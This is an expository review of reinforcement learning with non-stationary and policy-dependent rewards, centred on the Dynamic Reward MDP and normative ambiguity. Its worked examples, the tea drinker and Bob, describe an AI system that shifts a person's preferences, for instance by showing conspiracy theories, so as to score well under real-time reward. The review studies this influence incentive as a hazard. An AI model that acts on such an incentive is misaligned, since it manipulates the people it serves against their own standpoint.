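These worst-case guarantees give little indication of which method would earn the most reward in practice. In tests of RestartQ-UCB, Nonaka and colleagues found that it lost a lot of reward because it discarded everything it had learned at each restart and restarted on schedule even when its policy still worked. They propose three remedies. A partial restart raises each learned value only by the maximum amount the true value could have changed, given the variation budgets. An adaptive restart happens only when restarting looks worthwhile. A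 selective restart raises only the values along the path that led to a surprising result.

Under the adaptive rule, the agent restarts learning if it expects to earn more that way than by carrying on. Suppose it originally took one period to learn and has time for five more periods of that length. It earned 20 in the first period, 100 in its best and 40 in the latest. Carrying on should earn about 5 × 40 = 200. Restarting should earn about 20 + 4 × 100 = 420, with one period spent relearning and four at its best level, so it restarts. With only one period left, carrying on should earn about 40 and restarting about 20, so it carries on.

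The changes cut dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated environments and by up to 91% in a "combination lock", where the agent must find a long sequence of correct actions before it earns much. These results come from only two kinds of simulated environment, and the combination lock favours partial restarts because its rewards are so sparse. The version with partial restarts also needs the variation budgets, which Wei and Luo's method does not.

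Hu and colleagues advance the theory for bandits in which each option has a list of features, its reward is a weighted sum of them, and the weights drift. The available options also change from round to round, as when a website can show only certain advertisements to a particular visitor. Earlier methods based on optimism guaranteed a dynamic regret of order P^(1/4)T^(3/4) in this setting, where P is the total distance that the weights move. Hu and colleagues treat drift within a block of rounds as an error in a model with fixed weights, which lets them reduce the regret to order P^(1/3)T^(2/3), matching the lower bound. Their main result assumes that the agent knows P.

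Changing rewards are hard to track even without noise. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies the noise-free case, where one try reveals an option's current value. The agent still has to keep checking options that used to be bad, because one of them may have become the best without any change in the reward of the option it is using. With A options and a variation budget B of at least 1, the unavoidable regret over T rounds is of order √(ABT), which is about 1,400 for two options, a million rounds and B = 1.

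If B is zero and the agent knows it, trying each option once is enough. An agent that doesn't know B must either keep checking the options, which is wasteful if nothing changes, or risk missing an improvement for a long time. Zhang proves that, for noise-free rewards, any single policy must in some case do worse than one tailored to the true budget by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4), which is about 27 for two options and a million rounds, ignoring constants. Wei and Luo's guarantee is consistent with this because it allows for noisy rewards, and their bound is too loose to show this gap when rewards are noise-free.

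### How long it takes to update a solution

Regret measures lost reward but not computing time. An agent that learns of a change immediately still has to work out how it affects the rest of its plan. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study how long this takes in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, where an adversary repeatedly alters one state-action pair of an MDP the agent has already solved. Each update may change the pair's reward and shift probability from one next state to another.

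Their theorem bounds the average time per update over a long sequence of changes. With S states, A actions and a horizon of H, no algorithm can keep an approximate value of the starting state up to date in much less than S × A × H time per update, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false. The bound holds even if the algorithm only has to tell whether the best policy is worth at least H/4 at some point in the sequence or never more than H/100. For a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, S × A × H is a billion, so updating after a tiny change would take nearly as long as going through the whole MDP again. Adding a new action is much easier, because the time needed depends on the horizon and the desired accuracy but not on the number of states.

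The proof starts with two collections of n small sets, B₁ to Bₙ and C₁ to Cₙ, and uses an MDP to test whether any C lies wholly inside some B. In a simplified version of the MDP, the agent picks one of the Bs, lands on a random element of it, and reaches a rewarding state if that element belongs to the current C. The best policy's value then shows how much of the current C the best B covers. Because the sets are small, replacing one C with the next takes only a few updates. After going through all the Cs, the algorithm has in effect compared n² pairs of sets using little more than n updates. If each update took much less than n steps, all the comparisons together would take much less than n² steps, which SETH rules out.

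Papadimitriou and Peng's abstract refers to changing "the probabilities or the reward", but the hard case in their proof changes only the transition probabilities. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence than the abstract suggests about problems where only the reward changes.

This result assumes SETH, which has since been refuted. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most k of them. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, and SETH says that for large k no algorithm does substantially better. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms that do substantially better. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm refutes SETH because it takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps for any fixed k, up to a constant in the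 exponent. Fortnow also points out that refuting SETH does not make its consequences false.

The theorem's "unless" clause is now satisfied, so the theorem no longer rules out fast updating, but this doesn't give us an algorithm for it. The proof shows that fast updating would give a fast algorithm for k-SAT, and nobody has shown the reverse. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors*, makes the same point about the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether two lists of sets contain a pair with no element in common. SETH also implied the conjecture that this problem takes about n² steps, and that conjecture is still open. Papadimitriou and Peng's set problem is closely related, so a similar bound on updating might well follow from that conjecture instead of from SETH.

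The new algorithm doesn't help in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Papadimitriou and Peng had taken their theorem as a sign that restarting may be better than updating. That argument no longer holds, but the dynamic-regret argument for restarts never depended on SETH.

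### Rewards that react to the learner

All the regret bounds so far compare the agent with a benchmark that faces the same sequence of reward functions. This comparison makes sense if the change is exogenous, but it can be badly misleading if the agent's own actions cause the change. Suppose, for simplicity, that the tea drinker's taste adapts in a single day. After a day with sugar, she values sweet tea at 4 and plain tea at 2. After a day without it, she values sweet tea at 1 and plain tea at 6.

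Someone who starts with a sweet tooth and takes sugar for 100 days earns 400. Plain tea would have been worth only 2 on each of those days, so her static regret is zero. Her dynamic regret is also zero, because sugar was the best choice each day given her taste that day. Yet if she had taken plain tea throughout, she would have earned 2 on the first day and 6 on each of the other 99, for a total of 596.

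Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced policy regret to capture this loss, in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward at step t, which may depend on every action so far. Ordinary static regret changes only the latest action:

maxₐ Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

Policy regret replaces the whole past as well:

maxₐ Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

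The tea drinker's policy regret is 596 − 400 = 196. Even-Dar and colleagues use a measure that partly matches policy regret, since they credit a fixed policy with the states it would have reached. But they hold the sequence of reward functions fixed, so they would miss a change of taste unless the modeller had included it in the state.

Arora and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every such environment. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment gives a reward of 0 at every step if the agent starts with the action it was more likely to choose, and 1 at every step otherwise. The agent's expected total reward is at most T/2, but always taking the other action would have earned T. The agent cannot recover the difference by learning, because its first action determines all later rewards. Its ordinary regret is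 still at most 1, because after the first step both actions give the same reward.

Learning becomes possible if the effects of an action wear off. When rewards depend on only the last few actions, the agent can repeat each action for a block of steps, long enough to see the reward it gets once the rewards have adjusted. Arora and colleagues show that this turns an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T into one with policy regret of order T^(2/3). The tea drinker would average 5.6 a day over ten days of plain tea, enough to show that it beats sugar. If she tried it for only one day, she would get 2 and probably go back to sugar.

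*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic, 2023) studies the same kind of feedback in a full MDP, where the reward function and the transitions both depend on the policy in use. A recommendation system, for instance, may change what its users like and how they behave. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the MDP it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is evaluated in the MDP it produces.

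A stable policy can be far from the best one. "Always sugar" is stable because, for someone who always takes sugar, sweet tea is worth 4 and plain tea 2. "Always plain" is also stable, and it yields more reward. Mandal and colleagues prove that an agent that repeatedly observes its current environment and re-optimises for it will settle on a stable policy if the environment reacts weakly enough to the policy and a penalty term keeps each new policy from overreacting. But a tea drinker who started with sugar could settle on always taking it and never find out that always drinking plain tea would give her more reward. Engineers commonly retrain systems in roughly this way.

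Whether she was missing something depends on how her days are scored. The comparison of 596 with 400 scores each day by her taste on that day, just as dynamic regret and the real-time reward objective score each step by the reward function in force at that step. Under the taste she started with, a hundred days of plain tea are worth 200 and a hundred days of sweet tea are worth 400, so she was right to take sugar. Under the taste she would have acquired, the plain tea is worth 600 and the sweet tea 100. Scoring each day by that day's taste also gives an assistant acting for her a reason to change her taste (an influence incentive), whether or not she would want it to.

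## Models in which one step has several evaluations

The tea drinker should have taken sugar according to one of her tastes but not according to the other. Policy regret cannot represent this conflict because it gives each day only one score. The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues scores each step under every reward function the person might come to have, and does not specify which of these functions should count.

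### The parts of a DR-MDP

A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are the states and actions, as in an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of reward parameters, and each θ stands for one condition the person might be in. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next reward parameter, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

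In these models, every reward function assigns a value to every step, including steps taken while another reward function is in force. A model of the tea drinker needs only one state, two actions and two reward parameters, one for each taste. A sweet cup that is worth 4 under her taste at the time is worth 1 under the taste she would have if she gave up sugar.

People sometimes evaluate the same step differently at different times. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request of hers for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. In her first request, she evaluated later steps from a standpoint she no longer held when they came. A model that bases each step's reward only on the person's evaluation at that step cannot account for that request.

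Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as what the best available reward-learning method would produce if it were used to learn how a person in condition θ would evaluate every possible step. Many of those evaluations are answers to hypothetical questions, such as how Alice would feel today about eating a burger next year.

### Normative ambiguity

A policy in a DR-MDP can depend on the state, the reward parameter in force and the time. It is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

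E_π [ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Here θ stays the same throughout the sum, so the policy is scored from one standpoint even if the person changes along the way.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. An ordinary MDP has only one θ, so it is never ambiguous. Reward functions can differ without causing ambiguity. If someone scores tea at 5 and coffee at 3, and later scores them at 50 and 30, tea is the better choice under both scorings.

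A case can also count as ambiguous when the disagreement is fairly mild, because the definition doesn't measure how serious a conflict is. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career or do nothing. Whether stuck, a cook or a teacher, Taylor would rank staying stuck last, but once in either career would prefer it to the other. No choice is best from every standpoint, so the case is ambiguous, even though the assistant clearly should do something.

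To choose a policy in an ambiguous case, someone has to specify a utility function U(ξ), which gives a single number to each whole trajectory ξ. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected U. A trajectory records the reward parameters as well as the states and actions, so U can draw on any of them. Two simple choices are

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) and U_IR(ξ) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

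The first is the real-time reward objective, which gave the tea drinker's totals of 596 and 400. The second is the initial reward objective, which scores every step by the reward function in force at the start. (Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and prove that any choice of U turns the DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP with a larger state.)

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example has one state and two reward parameters. At each step, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist (θ_influenced), or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural condition (θ_natural), which is also where he starts. The rewards are:

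| Standpoint | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| θ_natural | 10 | −100 |
| θ_influenced | −100 | 100 |

From a fixed standpoint, an action's score does not depend on Bob's current condition, so one can choose the best action for each step separately. Under R_natural, doing nothing scores 10 at every step and showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100, even when he is a conspiracy theorist. Under R_influenced, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100, even when he is in his natural condition. Over three steps, always doing nothing is worth 30 from the natural standpoint and −300 from the influenced one, while always showing him conspiracy theories is worth −300 and 300 respectively. The two standpoints have no optimal policy in common, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

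Under the real-time objective, natural Bob scores the first step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, that step costs 100, but influenced Bob scores all the later ones:

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 200 = 100 |
| 4 | 40 | −100 + 300 = 200 |

Influencing Bob at every step beats never influencing him only when the horizon is three steps or longer. Backward induction confirms that no mixture of the two does better. With two steps left and Bob in his natural condition, doing nothing is worth 20 and influencing him is worth 0. With three steps left, influencing him is worth −100 + 200 = 100, while doing nothing is worth 10 now and at most 20 afterwards. Carroll and colleagues' main text gives the same threshold, but one of their tables lists influence as optimal in this example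 at every horizon, and another lists it as optimal at horizons of two or more.

The threshold depends on adding natural Bob's numbers to influenced Bob's, which assumes that they are on one scale (intertemporal comparability). Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers as plausible reports from someone in each condition, and as with Monday's and Friday's rewards, nothing fixes the exchange rate between them. If natural Bob's scores are doubled, influence has the higher total only from four steps on. If they are multiplied by ten, influence scores −1,000 at the first step and 100 at each later one, while inaction scores 100 at every step, so influence never has the higher total. The normative ambiguity is much more robust than the threshold of three, because it depends only on which policies are best from each standpoint, and neither change affects that.

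### How the model differs from its neighbours

Several older models also involve more than one reward function. The closest is the multi-objective MDP. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) sets out its general form, in which the total reward for a trajectory is a list with one number for each objective. A utility function u usually turns this list into a single number. If u is a weighted sum, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

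Choosing u is much like choosing U(ξ), as Carroll and colleagues point out. But a multi-objective MDP applies the same objectives to every trajectory, whereas in a DR-MDP the objectives that should evaluate a trajectory may depend on the trajectory, because the agent's actions affect who the person becomes. A multi-objective MDP also does not record which reward function was active at each step.

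Bob's case shows why that record matters. Suppose a modeller treats his two reward functions as two objectives, and the system acts for two steps. Showing conspiracy theories and then doing nothing gives totals of −90 on the natural objective and 0 on the influenced one. Doing nothing and then showing them gives the same totals, so no u can distinguish the two plans. Their real-time totals, however, differ. The first plan totals −200, because natural Bob scores the conspiracy theories at −100 and influenced Bob scores the inaction at −100. The second totals 10 − 100 = −90, because natural Bob scores both steps.

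Multi-objective models with changing weights, like Bui and Huynh's, are closer to a DR-MDP. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, which adds the preferences to the state, but the rule for changing them comes from outside the agent. If the weights also responded to the agent's actions, each set of weights could serve as a θ. The model would then be a DR-MDP once the modeller allowed new steps to be evaluated with old weights.

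*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) also notes a resemblance to reward machines. Like θ, the state of a reward machine changes with events and determines what the next step earns. But when the mail robot's second delivery earns nothing, the reward it would have earned in the state "not yet" is no reason to think the delivery was worth something. In a DR-MDP, an evaluation from an earlier θ may be a serious objection.

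Another group of models has several candidate reward functions because the agent does not know which one is right. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), for example, assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with one fixed set of unknown weights, and estimates those weights from people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories. More comparisons bring the estimate closer to the true weights. In Bob's case, there is no single true reward function to estimate, since both of his reward functions are fully known and still conflict.

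An assistant that confuses the two situations could make serious mistakes. Suppose it is unsure whether Bob likes conspiracy theories, so it shows him some and then asks. He says he loves them. If the assistant assumes his reward function is fixed, it will conclude that he always would have loved them, when in fact it has just changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues point to a lack of research on telling such changes apart from discoveries.

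Some uncertain-reward models don't assume that the agent will learn which reward function is correct. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) takes a set of feasible reward functions and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where the regret under each function is the shortfall against the best policy for that function. In Bob's case, over three steps, the maximum regret is 600 for always doing nothing and 330 for always showing him conspiracy theories. It is 220 for showing them at exactly two of the three steps, the lowest for any fixed sequence of actions. This is a sensible hedge if one of the two reward functions is correct and nobody knows which. It is hard to defend as a way of treating Bob, and like the real-time total, it compares his two sets of numbers on one scale.

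Stochastic games have several reward functions because they have several actors. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, each agent in a stochastic game has its own actions, reward function and policy. The agents' joint action determines what happens next, and *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) points out that a game with a single player is an MDP. A DR-MDP has several evaluators but only one actor. Neither natural Bob nor influenced Bob acts, and the AI system can settle its whole policy in advance. If Bob picked his own videos, each later Bob could overturn the earlier Bob's plans, and a game would be the better model.

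*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies a single agent that acts for several principals, each with their own reward function and discount factor. Like a DR-MDP, this setting has one actor and several evaluators, but all the principals are present from the start, and the agent cannot create a new one whose reward function is easier to satisfy.

### What the model assumes

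Carroll and colleagues assume that the modeller knows every reward function and the rule by which θ changes. In practice, the modeller would have to learn both. They sketch a method that learns one reward function for each θ from all the people who currently have that θ, and estimates the transitions from records of how people change. The method requires that different people can share the same θ, that they all change by the same rule, and that the modeller can observe each person's θ. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the DR-MDP but treats preferences as hidden, so the system has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language.

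Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusions, since the standpoints conflict even then. This seems right, because Bob's two reward functions would conflict however well anyone knew them. But the argument does not establish how often real people are in Bob's position, which would require data on actual changes of preference.

The model also restricts Θ to reachable reward parameters, those with some chance of occurring under at least one policy. This excludes standpoints that a person might aspire to but could never occupy, such as that of a perfectly informed version of Bob. Including them could only make ambiguity more likely, since an optimal policy would have to satisfy them as well.

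Influenced Bob exists only if the system shows Bob conspiracy theories. Because he is reachable, his evaluation makes the case ambiguous even for a system that never shows them. If the system could not influence Bob, the natural standpoint would be the only one, and doing nothing would be unambiguously best. So the power to change someone can be enough to make it unclear how the system should treat them. This is a reason to read "normatively ambiguous" as describing how the reward functions are related, not as a finding that both sides have a reasonable case.

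The model's reward functions cannot evaluate a change in the reward parameters θ, because R_θ depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Natural Bob can give a low score to seeing conspiracy theories, but he cannot separately object to becoming someone who enjoys them. A person also cannot make a wish about the future depend on what she will like by then. Someone who hates olives may be happy for a friend to serve them to her in ten years' time if she has come to like them, but R_θ gives the serving the same score whether or not she has. A modeller can avoid this limitation by putting enough information in the state to reveal θ. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate transitions between reward functions.

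In a simple version, natural Bob would assign a fixed penalty to being changed. Under the real-time objective, a penalty above 70 would be enough to prevent influence over three steps, but over ten steps it would have to exceed 700, because the gains from influence grow with the horizon. Kanwal and Tran would instead have the system improve a person's estimated well-being, subject to constraints on how it may change the person along the way. One constraint caps the total conflict between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another caps how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole trajectory, judged by the preferences they end up with.

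The cap on later dissatisfaction would not protect Bob. After a run of conspiracy theories, influenced Bob would not want any step to have been different, so the policy satisfies the cap. Doing nothing also satisfies it, because natural Bob would have no regrets either. To rule out the influence, a constraint would have to limit the change in Bob's preferences directly, and someone would have to decide how much change is too much.

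## Whether a fixed reward leaves the best policy undetermined

An MDP with a finite horizon and one fixed reward function has a best policy, but no policy is best for Bob from both of his standpoints. Carroll and colleagues argue that rewriting his case as an ordinary MDP does not remove the difficulty. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. A person's reward functions at different times give different scores to the same step.
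2. An MDP needs exactly one score for each step.
3. Nothing in the states, actions, transitions and reward functions determines which score to use.
4. The best policy is therefore undetermined until someone adds a rule for scoring.

The argument applies only to normatively ambiguous cases, where the best policy depends on which reward function is used. A difference in scores alone is not enough. Anyone who thinks tastes never really change will reject even this narrower version of the argument.

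An MDP by definition requires one score per step, but a decision-maker can compare some policies without one. If one policy is at least as good as another from every standpoint and better from some, the other can be ruled out. In Taylor's case, this rules out staying stuck but leaves both careers, so the best policy can be undetermined even when some policies are clearly bad. In Bob's case, it doesn't help, because each extra showing of conspiracy theories loses 110 points from the natural standpoint and gains 200 from the influenced one.

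Most of the dispute is about the third step. A DR-MDP specifies which reward function is in force at each moment, so real-time scoring needs no information from outside the model. A critic could therefore reply that the model already determines a score.

### Putting θ in the state

The critic proposes state augmentation again, adding θ to the state and using a single fixed reward function of the form R((s, θ), a, (s′, θ′)).

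However, each transition contains two reward parameters, θ before the action and θ′ after it. When the system first shows Bob conspiracy theories, θ is natural and θ′ is influenced. If the designer uses θ to evaluate that step, the reward is −100, and influencing Bob is optimal only when at least three steps remain. If the designer uses θ′, the reward is 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, so influencing him is optimal even when only one step remains. The designer could also store the starting parameter θ₀ in the state and use it to evaluate every step, in which case influencing him is never optimal. All three choices give ordinary MDPs with fixed reward functions, but their optimal policies differ.

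Carroll and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't settle how to score each step. If putting θ in the state means scoring each step by θ, the proposal is the same as the real-time reward objective, which still has to be defended. If it doesn't mean that, the choice is as open as it was before. This objection seems right. One possible defense of using θ instead of θ′ is that the person in condition θ is the one who lives through the step, but this is not obvious, because Bob starts the video in one condition and finishes it in another.

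Augmentation worked for breakfast because the hungry person and the full person agreed, so it didn't matter which of them gave the score.

### A plan that both reward functions reject

Real-time scoring can even favor a different policy from the one that is best from every standpoint. Carroll and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. The person starts in condition θ₀. Doing nothing puts them in θ₀, and influencing them puts them in θ₁. Under θ₀, doing nothing is worth 5 and influence is worth 0. Under θ₁, doing nothing is worth 25 and influence is worth 20. Influence is worth 5 less under both reward functions, so never influencing the person is best from both standpoints, and the case is not normatively ambiguous.

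With one step, the best plan is the same under real-time scoring. With two steps, the best plan under real-time scoring is to influence the person and then do nothing, which earns 0 + 25 = 25. With three steps, the best plan is to influence them twice and then do nothing, which earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

| Steps | Plan | Real-time total | Total under θ₀ | Total under θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing, nothing | 10 | 10 | 50 |
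| 2 | influence, nothing | 25 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | nothing throughout | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | influence, influence, nothing | 45 | 5 | 65 |

Real-time scoring favours influence because every score under θ₁ is 20 points higher than under θ₀. Subtracting 20 from both of θ₁'s scores would leave its ranking of policies unchanged, but the two-step plan with influence would then earn only 5 in real time, less than doing nothing would.

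Carroll and colleagues treat the example as evidence against real-time scoring, since an assistant that followed it would act against the person's wishes at every step. The example is less damaging than it looks. They don't say what the numbers represent, but a daily pill fits them well. Its unpleasant taste subtracts 5 points, and the better mood it brings the next day adds 20 points to every option. On any single day, taking the pill scores worse than skipping it, whatever the person's mood, but it is still sensible to take it every day except the last.

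They would reply that the reward functions should already reflect any such comparison between a person's selves. If she took tomorrow's mood into account when she scored the pill at 0, adding tomorrow's extra 20 points counts the benefit twice. So real-time scoring is sensible if the scores measure how good each step is to live through, but much less sensible if they are the person's considered judgements. The same table of numbers could come from either kind of score, so moving θ into the state commits the modeller to one reading without any new information about the person. This supports the third step of the argument.

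### Every scoring rule has its own MDP

A different objection is that MDPs are flexible enough to represent any answer. Carroll and colleagues prove this themselves. For any utility function U(ξ) over whole trajectories, they construct an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies:

- Each state is a complete history so far, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ).
- An action leads to the same history with the action, the next state and the next reward parameter added at the end. The probabilities are those of the original transition function.
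- Every step earns 0 except the last, which earns U(ξ) for the finished trajectory ξ.

Any sequence of events now earns exactly U(ξ) in total, and a given policy makes that sequence equally likely in both models. Every policy therefore has the same expected score in both, so the same policies are optimal. (This assumes that policies may depend on the whole history in both models, since U may depend on it.)

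For Bob over two steps, there are four possible histories. Three different scoring rules give three different sets of final rewards:

| Plan | Scored in real time | Scored by the starting θ | Scored by the final θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| nothing, show | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| show, nothing | −200 | −90 | −90 |
| show, show | 0 | −200 | 200 |

Each column defines an MDP with a fixed reward function. Doing nothing twice is best in the first two, and showing Bob conspiracy theories twice is best in the third. The construction takes a lot of computation, since 20 steps produce about a million complete histories. Simple rules need less information in the state. Real-time scoring requires only the current θ, and scoring by the starting θ requires only θ₀. Carroll and colleagues leave open which rules in general can do without the full history.

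Once the modeller has chosen a column, the best policy is determined, apart from ties. The theorem therefore shows that MDPs do not cause the difficulty. The DR-MDP leaves open which column to use, so someone still has to specify U.

### What a reward for each step can express

The reduction puts the whole history into the state. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that without that change, some aims have no suitable reward function, even for a single evaluator who never changes.

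Suppose a robot moves back and forth forever between two corridors, and in each it can keep left or right. Its owner accepts left in both corridors or right in both, but no mixture. If the reward depends only on the corridor and the side, the total for "left, left" plus the total for "right, right" equals the total for "left, right" plus the total for "right, left", because both sums contain the same four parts. Any such reward that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes the two mixed ones optimal as well. A reward can make exactly the two consistent policies optimal if the state also includes the side the robot last used.

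Discounting can cause a similar failure. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back, and the paper also assigns values to four routes with jumps. In an MDP with three states and a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the rewards for each move are determined by the values of the high path and the four routes with jumps. Those rewards make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

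The values satisfy the paper's seven conditions for rational preference. Those conditions lead to a discount factor that may vary with the state and action, and may exceed 1 for a while. This discount factor is similar to the γ(x) of Bowling and colleagues, which also depends on the latest step. A fixed discount factor can still give the best policy the right value, but may give other policies the wrong values.

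None of these results determines which of Bob's standpoints to use, because they all concern whether rewards can represent a single given set of aims or preferences. Two of the conditions in *Rethinking the Discount Factor* exclude conflicts over time: preferences over what happens next must not depend on the date or the history, and the agent must rank plans the same way before and after the action that leads to them. The paper shows how to satisfy the first condition by putting more of the history into the state, but that construction also takes a single ranking as given. Alice's ranking changes between her request for healthy food and her request for a burger, so one would first have to decide which ranking to represent.

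### Stable tastes underneath

Stigler and Becker would reject the argument's first step, since they attribute apparent changes of taste to changes in accumulated stocks, such as skill at listening to music. They explain even fashion without a change of taste. Someone who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and later gave them up may have wanted social distinction all along, which requires new styles.

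This position has strengths. Many apparent changes of taste may, like satiation, be changes in something else. It is also too easy to explain any puzzling behaviour by a change of taste, whereas a model with a stock has to specify how the stock builds up and what it does, and data can contradict those details.

But suppose that the tea drinker's basic tastes are fixed and that she has a stock of "plain-tea appreciation", which grows as she goes without sugar. Her enjoyment of a cup then depends on her stock on the day she drinks it, and adding up the enjoyment gives exactly the real-time total. The sum leaves out what she thinks in March of the sweet tea she drank in January, and what she thought in January about March. The stable-taste account therefore still relies on a scoring rule, real-time scoring, and assumes that enjoyment at different times is on one scale. That may be reasonable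 for tea, but it is harder to accept for Alice, whose early request was about how to treat her later wishes.

Economists can test whether a single utility function could explain someone's purchases. The test is based on Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy (2025) sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. Suppose that in May sugar costs 1 a bag and biscuits cost 2 a packet, and a shopper buys one bag and two packets for 5. She could have bought two bags and one packet for 4, so she must prefer what she bought. In June the prices are swapped, and she buys two bags and one packet for 5, though May's basket would have cost 4. No fixed utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain both purchases. Under Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases fits some such function exactly when it contains no cycle of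 this kind.

The test can reject a fixed utility function only for a particular list of goods. Stigler and Becker could add a stock of baking skill to the list, and the contradiction would disappear. Purchases that pass the test still don't determine the utility function's scale, because any increasing transformation of the function explains the same purchases. So even if a shopper's purchases pass every year, they don't show how to add one year's satisfaction to another's.

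### Whether behaviour reveals a true reward

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function that covers all their changes, since it would have to contain the correct way of weighing the person's different standpoints. Even if it exists, they see only two ways to learn it. The learning method could correct for every bias and inconsistency in the person's feedback, but this requires an accurate model of human error. The usual model, which assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often, is clearly wrong. Alternatively, the person could give feedback while fully informed and impartial, but nobody ever reaches that ideal.

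Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, has a more basic problem even when the agent makes no such errors. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. Such an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value, including its later consequences, and λ is the strength of the bonus. They assume that the observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly, along with the transitions, γ and λ. They prove that for any function v of the state, the reward function

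f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

makes π optimal, with v(s) as the value of each state. The observer can choose v freely, so infinitely many reward functions explain the same behaviour perfectly. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers.

In the daily pill example, suppose that λ is 1 and γ is 0.9, and that someone takes the pill on half of all days, whatever her mood. Perhaps the pill has no taste and she doesn't care about her mood. Or perhaps the taste subtracts 9 points and a good mood adds 10 the next day, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today. Both explanations predict her behaviour exactly. Watching her for longer would not reveal how much she values a good mood, which is the same kind of quantity as the 20 points that decided the earlier example.

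Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from the same agent's behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. If the pill-taker's γ fell to 0.5, she would still take the pill half the time under the first explanation. Under the second, tomorrow's good mood would be worth only 5 today, and she would take the pill on about 2% of days. But the method requires the reward function to be the same in both sets of observations, which an observer can't assume when the agent's tastes may be changing.

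### Tracking a reward that changes

The observer knows even less when rewards change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses the corresponding formula for a reward function rₜ at each step. The observer can choose a separate value for each state at each of T steps, which gives T × n free numbers instead of n.

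One way to narrow the possibilities is to look for the explanation in which the reward function changes least often. A greedy algorithm starts at the last step and works back to find the longest final stretch that one reward function can explain. It marks a change there and repeats the search on the earlier steps. This provably gives the fewest possible changes and takes polynomial time. The method works because the choice of explanation for later steps doesn't affect which earlier stretches a single reward function can explain. If a later explanation gives different values to the states, one can adjust the rewards in the earlier stretch to match, by the same amounts at every step, without changing the behaviour they predict.

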